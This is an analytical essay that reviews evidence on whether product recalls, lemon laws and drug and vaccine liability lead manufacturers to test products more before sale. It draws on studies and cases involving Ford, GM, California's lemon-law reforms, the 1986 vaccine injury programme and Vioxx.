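If recalls lead manufacturers to test more, the cars they build afterwards should have fewer faults. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, looked for this effect among 27 makes (brands such as Lexus or Buick) belonging to 14 companies. The makes accounted for about 95% of American passenger-car sales. The study has 459 observations, one for each make in each year from 1995 to 2011. In 75 of these, the make had no recall.

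The paper measured the size of a make's recalls by dividing the number of cars it recalled in a year by its sales in the previous year. For reliability, it used the Initial Quality Study, a survey by the research firm J.D. Power that counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days. The survey covers all of a make's new models, including models that were never recalled, so a better score suggests that the company did more than repair the defective cars.

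The effect of a larger recall depended on the make. In the main equation, each increase in recall size equal to a year's sales led to the following improvement, measured in problems per 100 cars:

0.684 + 0.025 × parts-sharing − 0.106 × brand quality

Parts-sharing is an index of how much a make's models share platforms, engines and factories, and its average is zero. Brand quality is the public's rating of the brand from 0 to 10, and it averages 5.11.

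Kalaignanam and colleagues illustrate the result with an increase of one standard deviation, which equals 4.09 times a year's sales. They report about 2.8 fewer problems per 100 cars at average parts-sharing, but only about 0.6 fewer at average brand quality. The figures differ because the first is 0.684 × 4.09, which leaves out the brand-quality term and so assumes that the public rates the brand zero. Including the average rating reduces the effect to 0.58, so the smaller figure is the one that describes a typical make.

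That is a small improvement for a very large recall. The average make in the study sold about 460,000 cars a year, so a one-standard-deviation increase in recalls means recalling about 1.9 million more cars. An improvement of 0.58 problems per 100 cars would spare the make's new customers about 2,700 problems a year.

Car brands with a good reputation responded least. For brands rated one standard deviation above the average, Kalaignanam and colleagues found no significant improvement after a larger recall. They suggest that buyers dismiss a trusted brand's recall as a one-off, which puts less pressure on the company to change. If so, the result fits the economic argument that a firm's response depends on how much a defect costs it. Sharing parts between models helped because fixing a fault in a common part improves several models at once.

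Injuries and later recalls also fell. After the same increase in recall size, a typical brand had 3.9 fewer injuries from vehicle faults per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70, and 0.27 fewer recalls a year, compared with an average of 7.3. However, the coefficients imply that better reliability prevented only 0.7 of the 3.9 injuries. Most of the fall in injuries must have another cause, most likely that the recalls repaired dangerous cars already on the road.

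*Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (Bae and Benítez-Silva, 2011) provides further evidence that repairs matter. It combines data on individual drivers' accidents with recall records and follows each vehicle model over time. When a model's recall rate rose by 10%, its accidents fell by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect was stronger for recalls classed as hazardous. It was also stronger for accidents that injured someone than for those that only damaged property.

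Models whose owners were more likely to get the repair also had fewer accidents in the following years, which suggests that repairing existing cars prevented some accidents. But careful drivers may be more likely to answer a recall notice and less likely to crash, so repairs may not explain the whole difference. Fewer accidents after a recall are also weak evidence that manufacturers test more, since a recall can prevent crashes even if the manufacturer never changes how it develops cars.

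### Whether recalls caused the improvement

If recalls caused the rise in reliability scores, the scores are better evidence about testing than accidents are. Part of the rise could be chance, because a make that has an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whatever it does (regression to the mean). Kalaignanam and colleagues reduced this problem by relating changes in each make's recalls to later changes in its own reliability. They also allowed for industry-wide changes from year to year and for the make's previous change in reliability.

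The results show some of this bounce. When problems fell by ten per 100 cars in one year, they tended to rise by about one per 100 the next. The pattern was stronger for the number of recalls, where an increase of ten was followed by a drop of about three. The controls should remove much of this effect from the estimates, but chance could explain the fall in later recalls more easily than the other findings.

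A harder problem is that a third factor may lead to both large recalls and better cars. Economists often deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Kalaignanam and colleagues used advertising spending as an instrument for brand quality and petrol prices as one for injuries, but they had none for the size of recalls.

A new chief executive who wants to improve quality may have the company go through old complaints, recall millions of cars and tighten up its factories at the same time. The large recall would then come before the improvement without causing it. Ford's recent record fits this pattern. *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides* (Conway, 2026) reports that Ford had the most recalls in the industry in 2025 and was the top mainstream brand in the Initial Quality Study in June 2026. Under Kalaignanam and colleagues'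 method, Ford would count as a company that learned from its recalls, whereas Ford attributes the recalls to its efforts to improve quality. Both could be true, since the cost of earlier recalls may have prompted those efforts.

Kalaignanam and colleagues matched recalls with reliability scores from 6 to 18 months later, and a one-year lag fitted the data better than the others they tried. A new car takes several years to develop, so more thorough testing of new designs would mostly show up in later scores. Within a year, a manufacturer can inspect finished cars more carefully, which counts as pre-release testing, but it can also replace a supplier's part or retrain workers, which does not. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, says the improvement there took four years (Carscoops, *Jim Farley Says It Took Ford Four Years*, 2026).

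A survey of the first 90 days also misses defects that take years to appear. In late 2025, Ford recalled 1.4 million vehicles from the 2015 to 2020 model years because their rearview cameras might fail. Owners may have had no complaints when the cars were new. A company could therefore raise its score by fixing minor early faults without doing more of the endurance testing that might catch a dangerous defect.

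Kalaignanam and colleagues do not treat their results as evidence that manufacturers test more. They advise companies to screen products carefully before sale, and say this currently "is not a priority" because it competes with other aims, such as launching new products. They cite an earlier study of quality improvement for this and have no testing data of their own. If they are right, recalls led companies to fix faults in current production without making them much more cautious about the next launch.

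### Voluntary recalls and the loss of lessons

Manufacturers may learn more from voluntary recalls than from mandated ones. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) examined every recall by companies selling passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. They found that voluntary recalls reduced later mandated recalls more than mandated recalls did. They attribute this partly to shallower learning after a mandated recall. One theory they consider is that a company acting under orders becomes defensive and does not examine the causes properly. The results differed between generalist and specialist manufacturers.

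If this explanation is correct, a regulator that orders more recalls may get less improvement from each one. But the outcome measured, later mandated recalls, depends on more than the quality of the cars. If a company becomes quicker to recall cars voluntarily, the regulator has fewer recalls to order, even if the cars have as many defects as before. The finding could therefore reflect better handling of defects after sale, with no change in testing before release.

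Voluntary and mandated recalls may also involve different kinds of defect. In NHTSA's recent figures, the recalls it influenced were on average more than four times as large as the others. Faults in widely used parts may be harder to learn from, or manufacturers may resist recalling them because of the expense. The distinction between the two types is also uncertain. NHTSA counts 102 recalls that it influenced in 2025, whereas the data firm Recall Masters classes 447 of that year's recalls as mandated, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026).

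A company may later lose what it learns. Kalaignanam and colleagues found small reversals in reliability from one year to the next, which could mean that some improvements fade, though random variation would produce the same pattern. Ford's rearview cameras are a more concrete example. In March 2026, more than five years after the first camera recall, Ford recalled about 850,000 more vehicles because the camera image might not appear. They included Broncos from the 2021 to 2026 model years, so Ford built many of them after it knew about the earlier failures. The causes may differ, since the 2020 recall concerned a circuit board inside the camera, but better camera testing in general might have caught both problems.

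### What GM and Ford changed

In 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled cars with ignition switches that could turn off while the car was moving and disable its airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the matter for GM's board, found that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 even though it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. GM's managers then took more than a decade to recall the cars. These decisions were a bigger problem than a lack of testing.

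GM's response concentrated on defects in cars it had already sold. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress in June 2014 that the company had added 35 safety investigators and created an organisation responsible for the safety and quality of its products. GM issued 77 recalls that year, a record at the time. Across the industry, manufacturers recalled 40.6 million vehicles without NHTSA's influence in 2014, up from 13.1 million in 2013. Companies had apparently become much more willing to issue recalls, which takes less time than changing how they develop cars.

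Ford has had a strong financial reason to find faults earlier. It spent about $4.8bn on recall repairs in 2023, according to TFLtruck, citing Bloomberg, which is 29 times the maximum penalty in the camera case. Farley responded with a policy called "build and hold", under which Ford kept back newly built vehicles and tested them before sale, to save money by catching problems before they led to a recall. Ford nevertheless issued 58 recalls in 2024 before the penalty was announced in November.

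The penalty came with a consent order, an agreement that sets out what Ford must do to comply with recall law. Of the $165m, Ford had to pay $65m immediately, and NHTSA deferred another $55m. The remaining $45m went towards improvements at Ford itself:

- $20m for analysing safety data;
- $10m for a system to share documents during investigations;
- $10m for a laboratory to examine low-voltage electronics, including cameras;
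- $5m for tracing parts to individual vehicles.

Ford also had to make recall decisions faster and review three years of recalls to check that they covered enough vehicles. An independent third party oversees its compliance. The laboratory could help engineers test new parts, but the order as a whole concerns how Ford finds and handles defects after sale, because NHTSA penalised Ford for a late and incomplete recall rather than for selling faulty cameras.

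In 2025 Ford issued 153 recalls, about twice GM's old record. In *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls*, its chief operating officer, Galhotra (2025), attributed the increase to a strategy of finding and fixing problems quickly. He said Ford had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years. He also said it had greatly increased "testing to failure" of the engines, steering and brakes of current models, in which engineers run a part until it breaks. CBT News' *Ford posts record 152 recalls in 2025* adds that Ford expanded its software validation.

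The testing Galhotra describes takes place after a model's release. It can still benefit later buyers, because Ford uses the results to improve the vehicles it is currently building. For people who already own the model, the testing comes too late to prevent a defect and can only lead to a recall. More testing of this kind would raise the number of recalls at first, so Ford's record total is compatible with its claim to be testing more. But a company with poor quality control would also have a high total, and the 33 repeat recalls for software show that some of Ford's recalls resulted from mistakes in earlier ones.

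By mid-2025 Ford had also hired more inspectors, and its factories now take apart some finished engines to look for faults, according to The News International's *Ford major move to cut engine recalls* (2026). The engine checks are the clearest example of a manufacturer testing more before sale to avoid recalls. Because Ford does them on engines already in production, they can catch a badly machined part more easily than a design flaw. Ford has not published how much it spends on any of these tests, and it has an obvious interest in presenting a record number of recalls as a sign of diligence.

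## Lemon laws and claims data

A lemon law can make a manufacturer take back a single car that its dealers cannot fix, even if the fault is not dangerous, whereas a recall covers every car with the same dangerous fault. Lemon laws should therefore encourage manufacturers to find hard-to-fix faults before sale.

There is little evidence that lemon laws lead manufacturers to test more before release. California's court records show that owners sue some manufacturers far more often than others, but the difference depends on how companies handle complaints as well as on how they build cars. GM, the most-sued company, responded in part by sponsoring a bill to change the state's lemon law.

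### How a claim proceeds

In the early 1980s, about 98% of new cars in the United States came with a limited warranty, according to *Lemon Laws* (Vollmar, 1984). The manufacturer promised to repair or replace defective parts but not to take the car back. Dealers could insist they were meeting this promise as long as they kept trying to fix the car. Courts usually rejected that argument after several failed repairs, but going to court often cost more than the buyer could recover.

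Lemon laws set a point at which the repairs have failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1755 (Kalra)* (2024) describes the thresholds in that state, which apply during the first 18 months or 18,000 miles, whichever ends sooner:

- two repair attempts for a fault likely to cause death or serious injury;
- four attempts for any other fault that substantially impairs the car's use, value or safety;
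- more than 30 days in total off the road for repairs.

Once a buyer reaches one of these thresholds, the law presumes that the manufacturer has had enough chances to repair the car. The manufacturer must then prove otherwise or provide a refund or a replacement, whichever the buyer prefers. If it refuses, the buyer can go to court or, with many manufacturers, to arbitration. A manufacturer that loses in court also pays the buyer's legal fees, and if it broke the law wilfully, it may owe a penalty of up to twice the damages. A $40,000 car could therefore cost it $120,000 plus fees.

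Arbitration is quicker, but the results depend on who runs it. *Obligations and Penalties under Lemon Laws* (Centner and Wetzstein, 1995) cites Consumer Reports figures showing that buyers won 48–77% of cases in state-run programmes and 10–30% in industry-run ones. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases each programme receives.

States also differ in how much a lemon costs the manufacturer. The Center for Auto Safety's *Lemon Law Rank Explanations and Examples* notes that Kentucky's protection ends after 12 months or 12,000 miles, while Vermont's lasts as long as the warranty. Most states let the manufacturer reduce the refund to account for the buyer's use of the car. A common formula divides the miles driven before the first repair attempt by 120,000 and multiplies the result by the price. If a $40,000 car first went in for repair at 6,000 miles, the deduction would be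 $2,000. Connecticut counts all the miles up to the car's return. Under the same formula, an owner who had driven 18,000 miles by then would lose $6,000, so the manufacturer would gain by delaying the return.

### Whether the laws led to better cars

All fifty states passed lemon laws between 1982 and 1994, starting with California and Connecticut. Shaffer and Ostas (2001), in *Exploring the Political Economy of Consumer Legislation*, attribute the laws mainly to an alliance of consumer advocates and car dealers at the manufacturers' expense. Because the states acted at different times, a researcher could check whether cars improved sooner where a law came earlier, but there may be no study that does this.

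A comparison between states would probably miss any effect on testing, because manufacturers sell the same models nationwide. If Connecticut's law led a company to test a gearbox more thoroughly, buyers in states without a law would get the better gearbox too. A better comparison would be between manufacturers, to see whether those that sold a larger share of their cars in states with early lemon laws improved first.

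Centner and Wetzstein calculate in theory how large a penalty must be to change a manufacturer's behaviour. Leaving aside the manufacturer's attitude to risk, the minimum penalty per defective vehicle is the extra cost of precaution per vehicle divided by the fall in the chance of a defect. If more testing adds $100 to the cost of each car and cuts the share of lemons from 2% to 1%, a lemon must cost the manufacturer at least $10,000 for the testing to be worthwhile.

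Centner and Wetzstein use the model to compare cars with tractors, which had separate lemon laws in four states. The tractor laws covered fewer defects and compensated farmers for fewer losses, so the model implies that tractors would have more defects than cars. Confirming this prediction would require data on actual tractors.

Wisconsin required used-car dealers to tell buyers about all known defects. In *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission, Lacko (1986) compared used cars in Wisconsin with those in other states to test whether this rule improved the cars dealers sold. The data came from a telephone survey in late 1979 and early 1980 that covered 1,008 purchases, 189 of them in Wisconsin. Buyers rated their car's mechanical condition out of ten and reported any repairs since buying it and what they cost.

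After allowing for differences such as age, mileage and the model's reputation, Lacko found that cars from Wisconsin dealers were not significantly better on any of the three measures than cars from dealers elsewhere. Prices were no different either.

Lacko found no sign that sellers of cars up to seven years old knew more about their condition than buyers did, so the law may have had little to correct among those cars. Sellers did seem to know more about older cars. Buyers had repaired 62% of the older cars they found through newspaper advertisements, but only 37% of those they bought from friends and relatives. Disclosure might have helped buyers of older cars, but the sample included only 13 such cars from Wisconsin dealers, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

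The Wisconsin law was also weaker than a lemon law. It required dealers to disclose defects, not to refund the price, and it covered only defects they knew about, so a dealer could avoid the duty by not inspecting a car closely. At the time of the survey, most dealers seem to have handed over the disclosure form as the buyer was signing the contract. The result is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone improves quality, but it is weak evidence about refunds.

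### Why owners sue GM more often than Toyota

California has much better data on claims than on quality. *The Auto Lemon Index*, compiled by the consumer group CALPIRG Education Fund and two other non-profits, counts 34,397 lemon-law suits in the state's courts from 2018 to 2021. Californians registered more than 7 million new vehicles in those years. Owners sued Toyota once for every 2,029 new Toyotas registered, and GM once for every 78 new GM vehicles, a rate about 26 times as high.

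GM's cars were probably not 26 times as likely to be lemons. If they were twice as likely, the owner of a GM lemon must still have been 13 times as likely to sue. CALPIRG Education Fund itself lists other causes, including how well dealers handle complaints, whether they have enough skilled technicians and how long the warranty lasts. A longer warranty gives a fault more time to turn into a claim, so offering one can lead to more lawsuits.

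Settlement policy probably matters most. A manufacturer that buys back lemons promptly will rarely appear in court records, however many it makes. Others resist buying them back. A letter in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 26 (Umberg)* (2025) quotes a 2022 decision in which a court wrote that FCA, the maker of Chrysler and Jeep vehicles, "operates in open defiance" of the state's lemon law. According to the court, FCA considered it a losing proposition to buy back lemons promptly and resell them at a deep discount.

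Lawyers also affect the number of suits. Because the manufacturer pays a successful buyer's legal fees, a law firm can make a living from claims that would otherwise be too small to pursue. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1755 (Kalra)* (2024) puts filings at 4,500 in 2015. By 2024 they had reached 30,190, according to Bowman and Brooke's *Surge in Auto Lawsuits Post-AB 1755 Raises Red Flags* (2025), which gives figures collected by a law firm that defends manufacturers. A decline in car quality cannot explain all of this nearly sevenfold rise. According to LexisNexis data, owners filed more than 17,000 of the 2024 suits in Los Angeles and Orange Counties. That is over half the total, in an area with about a third of the state's population, which suggests that claims depend partly on where specialist lawyers work.

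### What the claims cost per car

The table shows what the 2018–2021 rates would imply for cars registered in California, assuming a lawsuit costs the manufacturer $30,000 on average, including the refund and legal fees.

| | GM | Toyota |
|---|---|---|
| New cars registered per suit | 78 | 2,029 |
| Suits per 100,000 cars | 1,282 | 49 |
| Cost per 100,000 cars | $38.5m | $1.5m |
| Cost per car | $385 | $15 |

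The $3m test from the earlier example would pay for itself if it prevented 100 of these suits. For GM, that is about 8% of the suits from 100,000 cars. Toyota would have to sell more than 200,000 cars to face 100 suits, so fear of lemon claims can hardly be why its cars are reliable.

PIRG, the network to which CALPIRG belongs, credits the lemon law with a major role in getting manufacturers to invest in design and production. If so, GM would have had a far stronger reason than Toyota to improve, and the gap between them should close. But Toyota's advantage goes back at least to 2013–2016, when it was also the major manufacturer least likely to end up in court, according to a law firm's nationwide search of court records covered in Auto Remarketing's *Study shows OEMs involved in most lemon law cases*.

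One explanation is that the sums are too small to matter much. GM designs cars for the whole country, but the $385 applies only to cars sold in California. If a tenth of its American sales are there and owners in other states rarely sue, the average across all its American cars is about $38 per car. Recall repairs can cost far more. Ford's bill for them in 2023 was $4.8bn, or about $1,100 per vehicle, assuming it sold around 4.4 million worldwide.

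A poor reputation is also expensive. In Lacko's data, used cars sold for about 11% less if Consumer Reports rated the model's reliability worse than average. The manufacturer should bear some of that loss, because buyers of new cars care about resale value. By comparison, $385 is less than 1% of the price of a $40,000 car.

GM may also have already done all the testing that saves more money than it costs. Its total claims costs could still be high if its remaining faults were especially hard to find.

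Finally, resisting claims can cost a manufacturer less than settling or preventing them. If 100 owners have lemons and the manufacturer buys back every car, losing $15,000 on each after reselling it, the total cost is $1.5m. If it refuses and only 30 owners sue, at a cost of $30,000 each, the total is $900,000. That averages $9,000 per lemon, which is below the $10,000 needed to justify the extra testing in the example above. A manufacturer that settles promptly loses $15,000 per lemon, so it does the testing and has half as many lemons. The manufacturer with more lawsuits therefore has less reason to test, because most of its dissatisfied customers give up.

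Penalties could reverse this by raising the average cost of a suit above $50,000. Prompt refunds would then be cheaper than fighting claims, and the extra testing would be worthwhile for both companies.

### How manufacturers changed the remedy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1755, which made these penalties easier for manufacturers to avoid. An owner seeking them must first demand a refund or replacement in writing. The manufacturer avoids the penalty if it offers one within 30 days and completes it within 60. Owners must also sue within a year of the warranty's expiry and no more than six years after delivery, even though some electric-car batteries have warranties of eight to ten years.

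GM sponsored the bill together with the Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent consumers. Ford and Stellantis (FCA's parent company) supported it, as did the state's judges, who wanted relief from a backlog of cases. Toyota, Honda, Tesla, Volkswagen and consumer groups opposed it. The companies that face fewer lawsuits from owners complained that the new procedures were unworkable and too generous to lawyers.

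Rosemary Shahan, who campaigned for the original lemon law, told KPBS (2022) that the most-sued manufacturers regularly try to get it repealed. According to her account in the Kiowa County Press, lawmakers agreed to AB 1755 only after GM and Ford threatened to back a ballot measure capping lawyers' fees in consumer cases. Shahan opposed the bill, so this is one side's version, but the sponsorship is on record.

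The bill could strengthen or weaken the incentive to test. California courts had held that a manufacturer must offer a refund once repairs fail, even if the owner never asks for one. Consumer groups warned that under the bill, companies could ignore anyone who complained only to a dealer. Suppose the 30 owners in the example who would have sued send a written demand instead, and each claim costs the manufacturer $18,000, including a lawyer's fee. The average cost of a lemon then falls from $9,000 to $5,400, which weakens the case for testing. But if the simpler procedure encourages 60 owners to claim, the average rises to $10,800, and testing saves the manufacturer more than it costs.

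Newsom signed the bill on the understanding that a second law would make it optional. That law, SB 26, took effect in April 2025 with support from GM, Toyota and Tesla. Manufacturers that opt in must follow the new procedures for five years, and in 2025 they could also apply them to cars they had already sold. CalMatters (2025) reports that GM and Ford opted in, along with dozens of makers of motorcycles and recreational vehicles. A change in the law could reduce the cost of defects in cars already on the road, when it was too late for more testing to prevent them.

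The reforms did not immediately reduce the number of lawsuits. Bowman and Brooke counted 19,359 filings in the first half of 2025, more than in the whole of 2022. The total was nearly 26,000 by the end of September, so filings fell from an average of about 9,700 a quarter in the first half to about 6,600 in the third quarter. The notice requirement took effect on July 1, according to BBB National Programs' *Navigating California's Evolving Lemon Law Landscape*. The drop could be temporary, because lawyers may have hurried to file before that date or owners may have been waiting for a reply to their demands.

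In *One year later*, the lemon-law attorney Kaufman (June 2026) still considered the effect of the reforms uncertain because some manufacturers had joined and others had not. In principle, researchers could now compare the quality of cars from the two groups. But the manufacturers chose which rules applied to them, and GM and Toyota had very different records before choosing.

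## Prescription drugs and vaccines

Drug companies have much less choice than car makers about how much to test a product before selling it, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve a medicine without clinical trials, in which volunteers take the drug and researchers record the results. Lawsuits can lead a drug company to test more only if the damages it expects to pay would justify more testing than the FDA already requires.

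In 1986, Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits. Vaccine prices then fell, and companies started more clinical trials. Economists later found no evidence that newer vaccines were less safe. Lawsuits over other drugs have mostly concerned warnings, and they seem to affect what companies disclose about a drug's risks more than how much testing companies do.

### What the FDA requires before sale

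A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, describe the three phases of trials that follow:

- Phase I: 20 to 80 healthy volunteers take the drug, so that researchers can check its safety and learn how the body handles it.
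- Phase II: a hundred or more patients take part, and researchers look for the right dose and for early signs that the drug works.
- Phase III: more than 1,000 patients take part in the most expensive stage, which aims to establish whether the drug works and to find rarer side effects.

The FDA can then approve the drug, reject it or ask for more trials. It also approves the label, which lists the diseases the drug can treat and its known risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* (2013) traces approval before sale back to 1938. Since 1962, companies have had to show not only that a drug is safe but also that it works. *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* (Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee, 2018) cites an estimate that about 14% of drug candidates win approval.

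Trials of this size can still miss rare harms, so companies must keep reporting harms to the FDA after launch. Labels often change as a result. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of American drugs for rare diseases between 1999 and 2018, found frequent updates to safety labels, but few concerned severe harms.

### What lawsuits can add

Philipson and colleagues model a company that chooses how safe to make a drug. Its cost per unit is

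C(s) = c(s) + d(s)

where s is the level of safety, c is the cost of production, which rises with safety, and d is the cost of lawsuits, which falls with it. Left alone, the company chooses the level of safety that makes this total smallest. The FDA also sets a minimum level of safety, and the company provides whichever level is higher.

Suppose fear of lawsuits alone would lead a company to enrol 2,000 patients in its trials. If the FDA requires 3,000, the company enrols 3,000 whether or not patients can sue. If the FDA requires 1,000, ending lawsuits could cut enrolment from 2,000 to 1,000. Economists call the FDA's minimum binding when it exceeds what the company would have chosen without it.

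Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's minimum is usually binding for drugs. They cite a 1993 RAND study which found that companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. This is reasonable evidence, but a cautious company might test more without running more trials, by enrolling more patients in a required trial or following them for longer. Liability could also affect things the FDA cannot easily see, such as how carefully a factory makes each batch or how candidly a company reports bad results. Philipson and colleagues accept that lawsuits may make up for weak enforcement by the FDA.

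Patients who sue over a drug rarely challenge its design. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a drug is often a single molecule, so a patient can seldom show that the company should have made it differently. Most courts also accept that some drugs are unavoidably unsafe, and they do not hold a company liable for such a drug if the company made it properly and gave adequate warnings. Patients therefore usually argue that the company failed to warn doctors about a risk it knew or should have known about.

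A company can reduce this kind of liability by adding a warning, which costs far less than another trial. As in the earlier worked example, this can leave it with little reason to test. Failure-to-warn suits may still encourage research, because a company can lose a case over a risk it should have discovered. But they give it more reason to publicise risks it has already found than to look for new ones.

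### The 1986 vaccine programme

Lawsuits over childhood vaccines multiplied in the early 1980s. Many concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which parents blamed for convulsions and other neurological illness. Between 1980 and 1986, people suing vaccine makers claimed a total of $3.6bn in damages. Congress feared that companies would stop making vaccines, so it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. The Act set up a compensation programme, which began work in October 1988.

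Anyone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the programme before suing the maker. Court officials called special masters decide the claims. If the injury appears in an official table and began within a stated time after vaccination, the special masters presume the vaccine caused it. Applicants do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that the maker was careless. Applicants who accept an award give up the right to sue. Those who reject it can still go to court but cannot argue that the maker failed to warn them.

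A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Until 1998, the tax reflected the expected cost of claims for each vaccine. It was $4.56 for DTP and $0.06 for DT, which protects against diphtheria and tetanus but not pertussis. Since then it has been $0.75 for each disease a vaccine covers. A company that makes a safer vaccine therefore pays the same tax as its rivals, much as a careful manufacturer in the 1970s often paid the same insurance premium as a careless one.

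#### The fall in prices

Philipson and colleagues compared the prices of DTP and DT before and after the programme began. DTP has a pertussis component that DT lacks, but this adds little to the cost of production. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, and the gap stayed about the same until 1982. DTP then became much more expensive as lawsuits over it increased. In a 1994 study, the economist Richard Manning had used this gap to estimate that liability made up as much as 90% of DTP's price.

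After the programme began, DTP's price before tax fell by 34%, from $11.78 in 1988 to $7.73 in 1995 (both in 2008 dollars). The price of DT rose slightly. The prices of vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which had also faced heavy liability, fell by 22% to 31%, while the price of the polio vaccine, which had drawn fewer lawsuits, did not fall.

This pattern is good evidence that lawsuits had raised prices. It is a less precise measure of their cost, because lawsuits may also have driven some companies out of the market and allowed the rest to charge more. Much of the money went to legal and administrative costs rather than to injured children. Manning estimated that companies spent $7 to $22 on these costs for every dollar of compensation.

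#### The comparison of safety

Philipson and colleagues assume that the vaccines already on sale in 1988 stayed as safe as before, because companies did not redesign them. But the programme might have encouraged companies to launch less safe products later. To check this, the researchers used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which has collected reports of suspected side effects since 1990. They divided the number of reports for each childhood vaccine from 1990 to 2006 by the number of children of the recommended age.

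Five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children, and eight that Philipson and colleagues classed as newer averaged 9.28. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the programme had not led to more dangerous vaccines.

The comparison is too rough to rule out a moderate effect. With only 13 vaccines, the averages are compatible with anything from about 18 fewer reports per 100,000 for the newer vaccines to about six more, a 40% increase. The vaccines also protect against different diseases, so their side effects would differ even if every company had been equally careful. Nobody checks whether a vaccine caused the harm in a report, either.

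The figures for pertussis vaccines show how misleading the measure can be. DTaP, a safer version, replaced DTP in the 1990s, yet the data show 8.43 reports per 100,000 for DTaP and only 4.35 for DTP. This is probably because the calculation divides DTP's reports by the number of all young children from 1990 to 2006, including those born after DTaP had replaced it. If children received DTP only until 1995, its rate would be about 12 per 100,000. That correction would strengthen the study's conclusion.

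Another problem is that Philipson and colleagues count the flu vaccine among the newer products, although *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) dates the first approved flu vaccine to 1945. Excluding it raises the average for the newer vaccines from 9.28 to about 10.3, still below the average for the older ones.

Better data might also have shown no effect, since companies had to put every new vaccine through the FDA's trials whether or not patients could sue. The finding is therefore consistent with liability adding little when a regulator already requires extensive testing. It cannot show what a company would do if no regulator required tests. The threat of lawsuits might then matter a great deal.

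#### The programme in 2026

The programme is still running. In July 2026, CBS News' *Vaccine court* described it as the place where Americans can take claims over rare vaccine injuries. The programme's coverage may become less certain because it depends partly on whether the government recommends a vaccine for routine use. In August, after an executive order on childhood vaccines, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a *Request for Information* (2026) on whether to change its recommendation categories. It asked for comments on the legal consequences of each category, among other things.

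In October, HHS announced a plan to study vaccine injuries more closely. The plan includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). These measures are meant to find harm once a vaccine is in use, but they could affect trials if they uncover risks that the FDA then asks companies to test for.

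### More vaccine trials after liability fell

Finkelstein's study comes closer than most to measuring testing itself, because it counts new clinical trials. It examines three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. One was the 1986 act, which reduced expected liability for vaccines against pertussis, diphtheria, tetanus, measles, mumps, rubella and polio. The others were a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would pay for flu vaccination.

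Using data from 1983 to 1999, Finkelstein compared the change in trials for the six affected diseases or groups of diseases with the change for 26 others, allowing for permanent differences between diseases and for trends common to all vaccines. The policies were associated with 1.2 to 1.3 additional trials a year for each affected disease. The average before the policies was about 0.5 a year.

This estimate combines all three policies, but Finkelstein also gives the number of trials for each disease in each year. The table shows the averages of those numbers before and after the 1986 act. It also shows the programme's initial tax as a share of the vaccine's 1988 price, using figures from Philipson and colleagues, as a rough guide to how large the liability had been.

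| Vaccine | Tax as share of 1988 price | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 41% (DTP) | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 8% | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 19% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Polio | 3% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of 26 unaffected diseases | – | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Companies started only two trials of new pertussis vaccines from 1983 to 1986, when lawsuits over the DTP vaccine were increasing, compared with 14 from 1988 to 1990. Heavy liability evidently did not lead companies to test many safer vaccines at the time, although it may have prompted laboratory research that led to trials later.

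The increase in trials does not closely match the fall in liability. Trials of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines did not increase, even though those vaccines had faced substantial liability. DT had faced very little, yet trials for diphtheria and tetanus increased sharply. That rise may be partly because Finkelstein counts a trial of a combination vaccine once for each disease, so a new DTP-type vaccine would raise the figures for diphtheria and tetanus as well as pertussis. Advances in pertussis research could also explain some of the increase.

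Finkelstein found no clear change in animal trials or patents, which suggests that companies were mainly moving existing ideas into human trials. Approvals for each affected disease rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 a year once a policy had been in place for at least seven years.

The FDA requires trials for every new product, so a policy that makes vaccines more profitable will lead to more products and therefore more trials. The study gives good reason to think that companies respond to expected profits, but an increase in total trials does not show that they tested each vaccine more thoroughly.

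### Vioxx

Drug companies have no equivalent of the vaccine programme, and lawsuits can cost them billions of dollars. Merck faced lawsuits after it withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and in November 2007 it agreed to set up a $4.85bn fund for users who had suffered a heart attack or stroke.

The trials that the FDA requires before approval could easily have missed Vioxx's risk to the heart. Ben-Shahar's estimate of 7.5 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 users implies only about four extra heart attacks in a trial of 1,000 patients, half of whom took the drug, which might look like chance. If 7.5 in every 1,000 comparable patients would have had a heart attack without the drug, a trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that Vioxx doubled the risk.

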